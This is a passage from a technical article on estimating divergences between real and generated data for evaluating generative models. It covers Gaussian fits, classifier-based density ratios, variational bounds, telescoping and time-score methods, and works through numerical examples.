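The Fréchet distance compares the same two fits differently. In the form used for FID, it is

‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + trace(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_PΣ_Q)^(1/2)),

where Σ is a covariance matrix and the trace is the sum of the entries on its diagonal. On a line, this reduces to (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)².

Unlike KL, the Fréchet distance doesn't depend on how much the two distributions overlap. Two normal distributions with means 1 apart and equal variances have a Fréchet distance of 1 whatever the variance is. Their KL divergence is 0.5 nats if the standard deviation is 1 and 50 nats if it is 0.1. The Fréchet distance is easier to compute than KL in high dimensions because it doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix. For 2,048 Inception features, that matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if the sample has 2,048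 images or fewer. Pillutla and colleagues could use Gaussian fits to estimate the divergence frontier only after drastically reducing the dimension.

The fits keep only means and covariances. This doesn't always make P and Q look more alike, and Djolonga and colleagues show a case in which the fits make the exclusive frontier look worse than it is. The fits can also make KL(P‖Q) too high or too low. In the table, P is a standard normal distribution, and the distances in the last two columns are between the Gaussian fits.

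| Model distribution Q | True KL(P‖Q) | KL | Fréchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal bumps at −0.995 and 0.995, each with standard deviation 0.1 | 18.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 per cent identical to P, 1 per cent around 100 with standard deviation 1 | 0.01 | 1.81 | 82 |

The first model has almost the right mean and variance but the wrong shape, so comparing the fitted distributions does not reveal its error. The second model reproduces the data almost perfectly apart from a few extreme outputs, which raise its fitted standard deviation from 1 to 10. These outputs add very little to KL(P‖Q), but they change the fitted density over the whole line. Plotting a few projections of the embeddings would reveal both problems. Fox and colleagues also note that image features may not follow a normal distribution.

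The direction of the error is predictable in one special case. Suppose that the third distribution R on the inclusive frontier has to be normal. If P̂ is the normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as P, then

KL(P‖R) = KL(P‖P̂) + KL(P̂‖R).

Replacing P with its fit removes the first term, which can only make the coordinate smaller. The same holds for Q. Djolonga and colleagues prove this for exponential families, a wider class. The result does not apply to the usual frontier, where R is a mixture of P and Q, which is rarely normal.

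### Fitting one flexible model to the mixture

A more flexible density model avoids the assumption of a normal shape. Djolonga and colleagues suggest fitting such a model directly to the mixture R_λ, as follows:

1. Set aside some real and generated items for testing.
2. Pool the rest, giving the real items a total weight of λ and the generated items a total weight of 1 − λ.
3. Fit a density model R̂ to the weighted pool by maximum likelihood.
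4. Compute the average of −ln R̂(x) separately for the real and the generated test items.

This works because R_λ minimises the weighted sum of KL(P‖R) and KL(Q‖R), and maximum likelihood minimises the same sum up to a constant. Separate test items matter because a flexible model can assign far too much density to its training items.

The two averages in step 4 are cross-entropies, and the evaluator has to subtract an entropy from each to get the frontier coordinates. KL(P‖R_λ) is the average over real items minus the entropy of P. In the four-outcome example with λ = 1/2, the real items have a cross-entropy of 1.087 nats, of which 1.030 is entropy and 0.058 is divergence. The entropy of Q differs from model to model, so the evaluator cannot rank models by KL(Q‖R_λ) using only the cross-entropies of generated items.

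One solution is to fit another density model P̂ to the real items alone and average ln P̂ − ln R̂ over the real test items. The expected value of this average is KL(P‖R̂) − KL(P‖P̂). A poor fit to the real data makes the estimate too low and a poor fit to the mixture usually makes it too high, but the two errors need not cancel.

Both fits have to be extremely accurate. At λ = 1/2, neither frontier coordinate can exceed 0.69 nats, while the log-likelihood of an image can be hundreds or thousands of nats. If one model fits 1 nat worse than the other, the resulting error is larger than any value the coordinate can take. An estimate below zero or above ln(1/λ) by more than sampling noise is a clear sign of failure.

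## Estimating with classifiers and variational bounds

A classifier that tells real images from generated ones only has to learn how they differ, whereas a density model also has to describe what they have in common. The classifier's output gives the density ratio directly.

Suppose the evaluator pools n real and m generated items. Around a point x, real and generated items occur in the proportion n·p(x) to m·q(x). By Bayes' rule, an item at x is therefore real with probability

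η(x) = n·p(x)/(n·p(x) + m·q(x)).

Dividing η by 1 − η gives (n/m) × r(x), so the density ratio is

r(x) = (m/n) × η(x)/(1 − η(x)).

The factor m/n corrects for unequal sample sizes. In the four-outcome example, 1,000 real items would include about 200 of outcome 3, and 4,000 generated items would include about 400. An item with this outcome is real with probability 1/3, so the odds are 1/2 and the ratio is 4 × 1/2 = 2. Without the factor, the model would seem to produce outcome 3 twice as often as it should, when the actual rate is half what it should be.

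The usual way to estimate η is to train a classifier with the logistic loss, which is −ln η̂ for each real item and −ln(1 − η̂) for each generated one. Its average is lowest when the output η̂ equals η. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Embed all the items, and split each sample into three parts for training, calibration and evaluation.
2. Train the classifier on the training part.
3. On the calibration part, adjust the outputs so that about 80 per cent of the items with an output near 0.8 are real, and likewise for other values.
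4. Convert each output into a ratio r̂ with the formula above, where n and m are the numbers of items in the calibration part.
5. Average f(r̂) over the generated items in the evaluation part.

Pillutla and colleagues leave out the calibration and split each sample in two. Some split is essential because, with vectors of 1,000 numbers, a linear classifier can perfectly separate 1,000 training items even if their labels are random. Without a split, a perfect model would therefore look infinitely far from the data.

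Step 5 can also use the real items, because the average of f(r) over Q equals the average of f(r)/r over P if P and Q have the same support. For KL(P‖Q), Q only needs to cover the data, because items that only the model produces have r = 0 and add nothing to the average of r ln r. The evaluator can then average ln r̂ over real items instead of r̂ ln r̂ over generated ones, which can greatly change the estimate. For example, two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 6 apart have a KL divergence of 18 nats. If the classifier has learned the ratio exactly, averaging over 10,000 real items gives 18 nats with a standard error of 0.06. Averaging over 10,000 generated items typically gives about 0.1 nats, because almost none of them fall where the ratio is large.

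The midpoint of the divergence frontier can be estimated without dividing by 1 − η̂. With equal numbers of real and generated items, KL(P‖R_λ) at λ = 1/2 is the average of ln(2η) over real items, and KL(Q‖R_λ) is the average of ln(2(1 − η)) over generated ones. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of these two, which equals ln 2 minus the lowest possible logistic loss. In the four-outcome example that loss is 0.650, which gives the correct 0.043 nats. Any classifier other than η has a higher expected loss on new items, so its estimate is too low on average.

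*Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) recommends evaluating models with p divided by the density of this equal mixture, a ratio that never exceeds 2. It cites numerical tests by Awaya and colleagues in which ordinary density ratios estimated with classifiers were severely biased when the sample sizes differed or the distributions overlapped poorly. Its method estimates the bounded ratio without a classifier, using a variational bound (explained below).

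### What calibration can correct

A classifier can rank items correctly and still give probabilities that are too extreme. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes the usual correction, which is to measure how often each output is right and then apply an increasing function that makes the outputs match those frequencies. It notes that this correction is possible even when the classifier's ratio is a poor approximation of the true one.

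Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of a good ratio. Calibration makes r̂ the correct ratio for the classifier's output, but that output is only a summary of the item. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every item is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives every model a perfect score. If a classifier gives outcomes 1 and 3 the same output, calibration cannot separate them, and the estimated KL divergence falls to 0.108 nats, as it did when the two shared a vector. By the data-processing inequality, a perfectly calibrated classifier can understate an f-divergence but cannot overstate it.

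One way to calibrate is to fit a kernel density to the classifier's scores for each of the two samples and divide one density by the other. *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) found that this can produce infinite log ratios at extreme scores, where the computer rounds a tiny density to zero. Computing each log density directly and subtracting avoids the problem.

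*Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) uses classifier ratios to fit physical models and adds other checks. It rescales r̂ to average 1 over the reference distribution, here Q. It also compares several independently trained classifiers and checks "reweighting closure", which is whether the generated sample resembles real data once each item is weighted by r̂. For text, the evaluator could compare the weighted sample with real data on average length or the frequency of common words.

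### Accuracy and total variation

Accuracy alone says something about the gap, even if the probabilities are unreliable. Suppose a classifier calls an item real whenever it falls in a set A. On equal numbers of real and generated items, its expected accuracy is half of P(A) + 1 − Q(A). The difference P(A) − Q(A) is at most the total variation, so

total variation ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1.

The two sides are equal for the classifier that labels an item real whenever p exceeds q. In the four-outcome example, that classifier has an accuracy of 0.55, which gives the correct total variation of 0.1.

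Suppose a classifier correctly labels 60 per cent of 1,000 held-out items as real or generated. With 95 per cent confidence, its true accuracy is above 57.4 per cent, so the total variation distance is at least about 0.15. This bound holds for any number of possible outcomes. The evaluator cannot get a matching upper bound, because a better classifier might exist.

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) uses a classifier's accuracy to test whether P and Q are identical. If they are, no classifier can beat guessing, and the accuracy on N held-out items is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4N). With 1,000 items, the test rejects equality at the 5 per cent level if accuracy is above 52.6 per cent. By the paper's formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55 per cent would detect the faulty four-outcome model 94 per cent of the time with 1,000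 held-out items but only 41 per cent with 200. Holding out more items makes the test more sensitive but leaves fewer for training, which may lower the classifier's accuracy.

In experiments, a small neural network with 20 hidden units detected the difference between sets of research papers from two different fields in essentially all of 500 trials with between 138 and 394 held-out papers. When both sets came from the same field, it wrongly reported a difference in 0.2 per cent of trials.

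Accuracy does not reflect how sure the classifier is. An item 1,000 times more likely under the data than under the model counts as one correct answer, and so does an item 1.1 times more likely. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's probabilities instead, so its test approximates the likelihood-ratio test, which is the most powerful test when both densities are known.

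Generative models can also memorise their training data. A copied item looks real, so the evaluator should use real items that the model did not train on. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest running the test against both the training data and held-out data, because a model that has not memorised should get similar results on both.

### Precision-recall curves from a threshold

Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally. Weighting them differently gives the precision-recall curve, as *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* proves. For each t, take the classifier that calls an item real when r is at least 1/t. The precision at that point of the curve is

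α(t) = t × (share of real items called generated) + (share of generated items called real),

and the recall is α(t)/t. In the four-outcome example with t = 0.75, the classifier calls only outcome 3 real. It gets 80 per cent of the real items wrong and 10 per cent of the generated ones, so precision is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.7 and recall is 0.93, as before.

The paper also proves that any other classifier gives values at least as high. Its algorithm therefore trains one classifier, tries every threshold on the held-out outputs, and keeps the lowest α for each t. A weak classifier makes the model look too good. For example, a classifier that labels every sample as real gives a precision and recall of 1 at t = 1, however bad the model is. A small held-out sample tends to make the model look too bad, because the lowest of many noisy values tends to be too low.

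### The variational bound

An evaluator can also train a network to maximise a lower bound on the divergence. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, derive it from the convexity of f. The graph of a convex function lies on or above each of its tangents. The highest line of slope s that stays below the graph is su − f*(s), where f*(s) is the largest value of su − f(u) over all u. Therefore, for every u and s,

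f(u) ≥ su − f*(s).

Now let T be any function that assigns a number to each item, and put u = r(x) and s = T(x). Averaging both sides over Q gives the divergence on the left. On the right, the average of r·T over Q equals the average of T over P, because multiplying q by r gives p. The result is

D_f(P‖Q) ≥ (average of T over P) − (average of f*(T) over Q).

The right side contains neither density, so the evaluator can estimate it from samples for any T. The two sides are equal if T(x) is the slope of f at r(x). Nguyen and colleagues apply f to q/p instead of p/q, so their f for KL(P‖Q) is −ln u.

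For KL divergence with f(u) = u ln u, the function f*(s) is e^(s−1). Adding 1 to T then puts the bound in a convenient form:

KL(P‖Q) ≥ (average of T over P) − (average of e^T − 1 over Q).

The trained network estimates a different quantity for each divergence. The table uses formulas from *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (Sreekumar and Goldfeld, 2021), with the factors of one half that this article uses for Hellinger and total variation. The last column is the maximum for the four-outcome example.

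| Divergence | Quantity to maximise | Best T | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | average of T over P − average of (e^T − 1) over Q | ln r | 0.139 |
| Chi-squared | average of T over P − average of (T + T²/4) over Q | 2(r − 1) | 0.2 |
| Squared Hellinger | half of: average of T over P − average of T/(1 − T) over Q, with T below 1 | 1 − 1/√r | 0.059 |
| Total variation | half of: average of T over P − average of T over Q, with T between −1 and 1 | 1 where p ≥ q, −1 elsewhere | 0.1 |

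A network trained to estimate KL divergence learns the log density ratio, while one trained to estimate total variation learns only which distribution makes an item more likely.

The Donsker-Varadhan bound is another lower bound on KL divergence. For any T, let Z be the average of e^T over Q, and let Q_T be the distribution with density q·e^T/Z. The ratio of this density to q is e^T/Z, so

KL(P‖Q) − KL(P‖Q_T) = (average of T over P) − ln Z.

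KL(P‖Q_T) cannot be negative, so the right-hand side is at most KL(P‖Q). It equals KL(P‖Q) when Q_T is P, which requires T to be ln r plus a constant. The network therefore learns the log ratio only up to a constant, and the evaluator must subtract ln Z from T to obtain ln r.

For the same T, the Donsker-Varadhan bound is at least as high as the bound of Nguyen and colleagues, because ln Z never exceeds Z − 1. Suppose a network has learned the correct ratio for outcomes 1 to 3 but gives outcome 4 a ratio of 1 instead of 0. The average of T over P is still 0.139, but Z is 1.1. The Nguyen bound falls to 0.039 nats and the Donsker-Varadhan bound to 0.043.

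### When the estimate is a lower bound

Both inequalities hold for true averages, but the evaluator has only sample averages. An estimate computed on the training items can be far too high. For example, a very flexible network can set T to 1,000 on every real training item and to −1,000 on every generated one, which gives an apparent divergence of 1,001 nats.

If the evaluator fixes T after training and computes the estimate on new items, the Nguyen bound is valid on average. Each sample mean is unbiased, so the expected value of the estimate is the true bound for that T, which is at most KL(P‖Q). An individual estimate can still exceed KL(P‖Q).

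The Donsker-Varadhan estimate lacks this property even on new items, because it subtracts the logarithm of a sample mean. The logarithm is concave, so this term is too low on average, and the estimate therefore overstates the bound on average for any given T. When T is close to ln r, the bound is close to the true KL divergence, so the bias can push the average estimate above the true value. A classifier's KL estimate has the same bias if the evaluator first rescales r̂ to average 1 over the generated evaluation items, because the two calculations are then identical.

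### Three sources of error

The network may be too simple to represent ln r, the samples may be too small, or training may fail to find the best network, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

Let P be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Q have the same mean and variance 4. The log ratio of their densities depends on x², so a linear classifier cannot represent it. With equal numbers of samples from P and Q, the best linear classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere, which gives an estimated divergence of zero, although the true KL(P‖Q) is 0.318 nats. More data would not help, but a classifier that also received x² could learn the exact ratio.

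Small samples usually lead to a much lower loss on the training items than on new ones. If the same network gives different estimates when trained on the same data from different starting points, training was imperfect, but this check can miss the problem if every run stops too early.

Nguyen and colleagues deal with sampling error by assuming that the class of functions contains the true ratio. If the functions have α derivatives in d dimensions, with α above d/2, their estimate of KL divergence has an error of order n^(−1/2), and their estimate of the ratio has an error of order n^(−α/(d+2α)). With 10,000 items, 50 dimensions and α = 26, and ignoring constants, the error is 0.01 for the divergence and 0.10 for the ratio. The divergence estimate can therefore be accurate even when the estimated ratio at individual items is not.

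Neural networks rarely contain the exact ratio, so Sreekumar and Goldfeld add the error from a network of limited size. For one hidden layer with k units and n items from each source, the expected error for KL divergence is at most of order

√(d/k) + √(d³/n).

The error bound has the same dependence on k and n for the chi-squared and Hellinger measures, and for the Donsker-Varadhan version up to logarithmic factors. No method can achieve a faster worst-case rate in n. This looks much better than the nearest-neighbour guarantees, whose exponents worsen with dimension, but it needs stronger assumptions. The main theorem covers distributions confined to a cube, and one sufficient condition is that ln p and ln q have at least d/2 + 3 bounded derivatives, which is 503 for vectors of 1,000 numbers. Even ignoring the hidden constants, reducing the sampling term to 0.1 at that dimension would take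 10¹¹ items.

The hidden constants depend on a limit M on the divergence and on the roughness of the log ratio. If the evaluator doesn't know M, the theorem lets the limit on the network's weights grow as ln ln k, and the sampling error is then multiplied by (ln k)⁷, which is about 750,000 for k = 1,000 hidden units. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible network, so it does not cover optimisation errors.

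Total variation is harder to estimate this way because its best T jumps between −1 and 1, and a network with smooth or gently sloping outputs approximates jumps poorly. The guaranteed error is of order n^(−1/(2d+6)) in the most favourable case the theorem covers. In two dimensions, reducing this to 0.1 would take 10¹⁰ items.

### Two normal distributions six apart

Let P and Q be normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 6. The log ratio is 18 − 6x, which a linear classifier can represent exactly, and KL(P‖Q) is 18 nats. If we draw 100 samples from each, usually all the real items fall below about 3 and all the generated ones fall above it, so a classifier can separate them perfectly.

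A classifier with its boundary at 3 might estimate the log ratio as b(3 − x), where the correct slope b is 6. But when the boundary separates all the training items, a steeper slope always lowers the logistic loss, so the learned slope depends on when training stops or on any penalty for large weights. A slope of 2 gives an average log ratio of 6 nats over real items, and a slope of 20 gives 60 nats, although both classifiers label every item identically.

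Held-out data may not expose the error. For b = 20 and 100 new items from each source, the Nguyen estimate is usually about 61 nats. Its expected value is below 18 only because the estimate becomes hugely negative in the rare case that a generated item is below 3.

Using the correct ratio does not solve the problem. At the optimum, the exponential term in the bound is the average of r over generated items. Its true value is 1, but r has a variance under Q of

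(average of r² over Q) − 1 = e³⁶ − 1,

or about 4 × 10¹⁵. With 10,000 generated items, the standard deviation of the sample mean is still about 660,000. The mean is nonetheless usually close to 0.02, because the values that bring the true average up to 1 come from items near x = 0, which Q almost never produces. The Nguyen estimate is then about 19 nats and the Donsker-Varadhan estimate about 22. About once in 100,000 samples, a generated item falls below 0 and lowers the Nguyen estimate by at least 6,500 nats. These rare samples help keep its expected value at 18, while nearly every sample gives an estimate above the true divergence.

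Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that this happens whenever the divergence is large. The variance of r under Q is the average of r over P, minus 1. The average of r is at least e raised to the average of ln r, which is the KL divergence. With n generated items, the variance of the sample mean is therefore at least

(e^KL − 1)/n.

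For 18 nats, the numerator is about 66 million. In the example with normal distributions, the true value is the square of that. A less accurate T can have a lower variance, but its bound is also lower. The ln N limit also applies to any high-confidence lower bound.

Song and Ermon ran experiments on 20-dimensional normal variables with a known mutual information, which is a KL divergence. The variance of the Nguyen estimate grew exponentially with the true mutual information, as predicted. They propose limiting the ratio in the exponential term to between e^(−τ) and e^τ, which reduced the variance by nearly two orders of magnitude with a similar bias. The variance of a mean of n values in this range is at most (e^τ − e^(−τ))²/(4n). The paper omits the square, which makes its bound too small.

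Limiting the ratio reduces variance but adds bias. In the six-apart example with τ = 5 and the correct log ratio, the Donsker-Varadhan version gives about 21.5 nats, however many items the evaluator uses. This is above the true value of 18 nats, so the estimate is no longer a lower bound.

Song and Ermon also tested the estimators on images, where the true mutual information is unknown. Combining two independent copies of a problem should double the mutual information. The classifier-like estimators passed this test only when the mutual information was small. Otherwise, their estimates barely increased. An estimator that fitted generative models to the images passed almost perfectly, but it failed when the true mutual information was zero. The KL divergence between P and Q also doubles if the evaluator joins independent items into pairs, so the same test works for a generative model.

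### The density chasm

*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this kind of failure the density-chasm problem. A classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate the ratio poorly, because easily classified items hardly affect the loss. For a real item, raising the output from 0.999 to 0.9999 lowers the logistic loss by only 0.0009 but raises the estimated log ratio by 2.3 nats.

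One experiment showed that small samples alone can cause the problem. It compared a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.000001 to one with standard deviation 1. The classifier had a single unknown parameter and could represent the ratio exactly, and a grid search found the best value, so neither a weak function class nor imperfect training could explain the error. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the estimate was still far from correct. Each fixed reduction in the error required multiplying the sample size, and other common losses behaved the same way.

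Rhodes and colleagues report that classifiers typically fail when the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats. This is only a rule of thumb, since the divergence in their own example is 13.3 nats. They instead estimate a chain of ratios between intermediate distributions. For exponential families, *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) describes another remedy, which is to replace the logistic loss with an exponential one and normalise the gradient steps. It also notes that an invertible transformation of the items cannot help by changing the ratio, because the volume corrections for p and q cancel.

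The bounded measures are much less affected. In the example with means six apart, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.689 nats, just below its maximum of 0.693, and a classifier can estimate it accurately from moderate samples. But we could not use that estimate to distinguish this model from one whose mean was 20 away.

### Artefacts in raw images

A classifier can also separate real from generated samples perfectly because of a detail that no viewer would notice. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained GANs of several sizes on photographs of bedrooms and faces, for between 1 and 200 passes through the data, and compared their images with 10,000 held-out photographs. Classifiers that received the raw pixels were almost perfectly accurate for every GAN, however its images looked, because all the generated images contained faint checkerboard patterns.

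The classifiers detected a real difference between the pixel distributions, but the result is useless for choosing between GANs, and their probabilities are little help in estimating the density ratio. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab instead used features from ResNet-34, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, the scores separated GANs that produced good images from those that produced poor ones.

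Pillutla and colleagues therefore train a linear classifier on embeddings from a frozen pretrained network. If the network's features could change during training, it could learn the checkerboard again. Freezing the embedding limits which differences the classifier can use, and the linear model limits how closely it can fit the training items. But a linear classifier misses any fault that affects only the spread of the embeddings, as in the example with variances 1 and 4.

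Freezing the embedding does not guarantee that real and generated data overlap. If the classifier still separates held-out real and generated items almost perfectly, the evaluator can look at the generated items it rejects most confidently. In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's tests, these were the worse-looking images. If the rejected items look fine, the classifier is probably using an artefact such as a file format, an image border or the length of a text.

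### Newer losses and flow-based ratios

Some recent work changes the loss so that it penalises errors in the ratio more directly. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) shows that a broad family of losses for density ratios can be rewritten as classification losses. An evaluator can therefore minimise them with standard software, then convert the predicted probabilities into density ratios.

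*A Spectral Framework for Closed-Form Relative Density Estimation* (2026) notes that the logistic loss corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, while the classification loss that corresponds to KL divergence is non-standard and less convenient to compute. It cites recent results on which classification losses keep a chosen measure of error in the density ratio small, and proposes using moments of the features instead of training a classifier. None of these losses supplies the information that is missing when the samples do not overlap.

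Antipov, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics*, estimate the ratio without a classifier. They train one flow model, which moves points smoothly between noise and data, and give it a label for the distribution it should imitate. To get the ratio at x, they follow a single path from x to noise and track the log ratio along it. This takes less computation than computing two likelihoods along separate paths and subtracting their logarithms, and it avoids accumulating two sets of numerical errors.

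The path can follow the flow for either distribution or a flow trained without labels. Their analysis favours a path that ends where both distributions have high probability, since the log ratio then tends to change less along it. The method assumes that the two distributions have the same support at every stage. It performed competitively on artificial problems with known ratios, and Antipov and colleagues applied it to measurements of gene activity in single cells. For a generative model, it would give the ratio between two fitted flows, so any error in fitting the real or generated items would remain in the estimate.

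## Estimating through intermediate distributions when the two barely overlap

To cross a density chasm, Rhodes and colleagues split the log density ratio into parts that are easier to estimate. They build a chain of intermediate distributions, called waymarks, from P to Q, and train one classifier for each pair of neighbours. With p₀ = p at one end and p_m = q at the other,

ln(p/q) = ln(p₀/p₁) + ln(p₁/p₂) + … + ln(p_(m−1)/p_m).

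Telescoping density-ratio estimation writes the log ratio between two distributions at a point x as a sum of log ratios between neighbours in a chain of intermediate distributions, and trains a classifier to estimate each term. The sum is exact for any chain whose densities are positive at x, because the intermediate densities cancel. Neighbouring distributions overlap, so each classifier makes mistakes, and these mistakes provide information about the ratio.

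### Six steps between two normal distributions

The earlier normal distributions, with variance 1 and means 0 and 6, have a KL divergence of 18 nats. Waymarks with means 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 divide the gap into six steps. The log ratio between neighbours with means k and k + 1 is k + 0.5 − x, and the KL divergence between them is only 0.5 nats. Real items average zero, so the log ratio averages k + 0.5 over them, which gives the third column of the table.

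| Means of the neighbours | Log ratio at x | Average over real items | Average if the output levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 − x | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 − x | 1.5 | 1.49 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.5 − x | 2.5 | 2.42 |
| 3 and 4 | 3.5 − x | 3.5 | 3.10 |
| 4 and 5 | 4.5 − x | 4.5 | 3.42 |
| 5 and 6 | 5.5 − x | 5.5 | 3.49 |
| Total | 18 − 6x | 18 | 14.4 |

Suppose each classifier is linear and is trained on 10,000 fresh items from each of its two neighbouring distributions. The estimated total, averaged over 10,000 real items, then has a standard error of about 0.16 nats. A single linear classifier trained to convergence on 10,000 items from P and 10,000 from Q would also give about 18 nats, but with a standard error of about 1.5. This standard error is larger because the slope depends mainly on the few training items near the midpoint, and only about 27 of the 20,000 fall on the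 wrong side of it.

The accuracy of the chain depends on the linear form being correct. The evaluator needs all six ratios at the same real item, near 0, but the last classifier trains on items near 5 and 6. Fewer than one in three million draws from the normal distribution with mean 5 fall below 0. In the last column of the table, each classifier is exactly right down to three units below its lower mean and gives a constant output below that, and the estimate drops to 14.4 nats. Held-out tests would hardly reveal the fault, because only about 7 in 10,000 of the items from a classifier's own two distributions fall in the constant region.

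Rhodes and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch between training and use. They call for further analysis, although it caused no trouble in their experiments, perhaps because their classifiers shared most of their parameters. Annealed importance sampling also uses a chain of distributions, but it moves the item along the chain and evaluates each ratio only where that ratio matters. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* replaces the separate classifiers with one multi-class classifier trained on the whole chain, so every output is also trained on real items.

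### Building the chain

An evaluator has no samples from the waymarks and must construct them. For continuous data, Rhodes and colleagues pair a real item x₀ with a generated item x_m at random and combine them:

x_k = √(1 − α_k²) x₀ + α_k x_m,

where α_k rises from 0 to 1. In the example, α_k = k/6 gives exactly the waymarks in the table. The formula is sensitive to the position of the origin, however. If the means were 6 and 12 instead of 0 and 6, the chain would overshoot to 13.4 before returning to 12. The evaluator should therefore centre the data first.

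For discrete data, each successive waymark replaces one more part of the real item with the corresponding part of the generated item. This could in principle apply to text, although the intermediate texts would be incoherent.

The mixtures R_λ that trace the divergence frontier would make a poor chain, because a mixture of P and Q contains no items in the gap between them. Even if the last waymark were a mixture with only 1 per cent real data, the final step to Q would still cover about 13.4 of the 18 nats.

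### The time score

More waymarks make each step easier but require more classifiers. Choi, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification*, let the number of steps go to infinity. The chain becomes a continuous path of densities p_t, here with Q at t = 0 and P at t = 1, and the sum becomes an integral:

ln(p(x)/q(x)) = ∫₀¹ ∂/∂t ln p_t(x) dt.

The integrand is the time score, the rate at which the log density at a fixed point x changes along the path. If the mean moves steadily from 6 to 0 in the normal example, the time score at x = 0 is 36(1 − t), which integrates to 18.

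One network s(x, t) can learn the time score for all t. Ideally, training would minimise the squared difference between s and the true time score, but the true score is unknown. Multiplying it by p_t gives the rate of change of p_t itself, and integration by parts then moves the time derivative from p_t to the network. With equal weight on all times, and apart from a constant, the loss becomes

average of (s² + 2 ∂s/∂t) over the path + 2 × average of s(x, 0) over Q − 2 × average of s(x, 1) over P.

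Every term is an average over samples. Training is slow, though, because it requires differentiating the network with respect to t and then differentiating the result with respect to the network's parameters. Choi and colleagues also found that training was unstable until they reweighted the different times, and that it took longer to converge when P and Q were further apart.

*Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (Yu, Klami and colleagues, 2025) avoids the derivative. Suppose Q is standard normal noise and the path gradually turns noise into data. Given the real item at the end of the path, the intermediate distribution is normal with a known mean and variance, so its time score has a formula. Many real items could have produced the same noisy point x. A network trained on the formula with squared error learns the formula's average value over those items, which equals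 the true time score. If Q is not normal, the formula can condition on one item from each source instead.

This made each training step about three times as fast on normal distributions (5 milliseconds against 15) and six times as fast on handwritten digits (58 against 347). However, the basic version could not be trained on the digits. Training on them worked only when the network predicted a separate contribution for each dimension and added them up.

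### How error builds up along the path

With K evenly spaced times, Yu and colleagues bound the squared KL divergence between the true and the estimated data distribution by

(average of L² over real items)/(2K²) + 2 × (mean squared error of the time score).

Here L limits how quickly the time score changes with t. In the normal example L is 36, so with a perfect network, 100 steps keep the divergence below about 0.25 nats. The remaining term, which does not shrink as K grows, measures the network's error on real items at every time. Training instead minimises the error on items from p_t, which look like the model's output near t = 0. At t = 0 in the example, the time score is 36 for a typical real item, but on the training items it has mean 0 and standard deviation 6. The network must therefore extrapolate to real items, as the last classifier in the six-step chain does.

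Yu and colleagues also prove that the network's contribution to the bound falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training samples, if the network can represent the true time score exactly.

Choi and colleagues partly remedy this by moving x during the integration from a typical point of one distribution to a typical point of the other. This requires a network that also estimates how the log density changes with x. In a two-dimensional test with a true KL divergence of 16 nats, this version had the lowest error of the methods they compared. But it directly compares p at one point with q at another. To get both densities at the same point, an evaluator who has only samples, and so no formula for either density, needs a further integral across the gap.

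### Removing the numerical integration

Evaluating the integral usually takes dozens of passes through the network for each item. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation*, reduce this to one. They write the time score as a sum of fixed shapes in time, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on x:

s(x, t) = h₁(x)g₁(t) + … + h_K(x)g_K(t).

Each g is a bump centred on a different time, and its integral has an exact formula. The network takes x and outputs the K coefficients, usually 400 of them. The log ratio is the sum of each coefficient times its bump's integral. The bumps overlap deliberately, because in a standard set of orthogonal functions that includes a constant, every other function integrates to zero, so only one coefficient would affect the answer.

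They tested the method on pairs of correlated normal variables with known mutual information. The table gives the root-mean-square errors, in nats, of this method and of Choi and colleagues' method, which they also ran, when the true value was 40.

| Method | Network evaluations per item | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical integration | 2 | 34.9 |
| Numerical integration | 10 | 2.7 |
| Numerical integration | 100 | 1.8 |
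| Numerical integration | 200 | 1.8 |
| One step, inverse multiquadric bumps | 1 | 0.7 |
| One step, rational quadratic bumps | 1 | 1.2 |
| One step, Gaussian bumps | 1 | 1.5 |
| One step, Matérn bumps | 1 | 21.4 |

Beyond 100 evaluations, finer integration no longer helps, so the remaining error of 1.8 nats presumably comes from the learned time score. The one-step method can do better, but its error depends heavily on the shape of the bumps. Inverse multiquadric bumps were the most accurate when the true value was 40 nats, but when it was 30 nats, their error was 2.4 nats, compared with less than 0.3 for Gaussian bumps.

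The number of bumps had no consistent effect either. In 160 dimensions, the mean absolute error fell from 1.66 nats with 400 bumps to 0.24 with 800, while in 120 dimensions it rose from 0.03 with 300 bumps to 0.39 with 400. Chen, Zhao and colleagues recommend choosing both settings on held-out data. (They give the correlation within each pair as 0.5, but their true values match a correlation of 0.8. At 0.5, the hardest case would have only 11.5 nats.)

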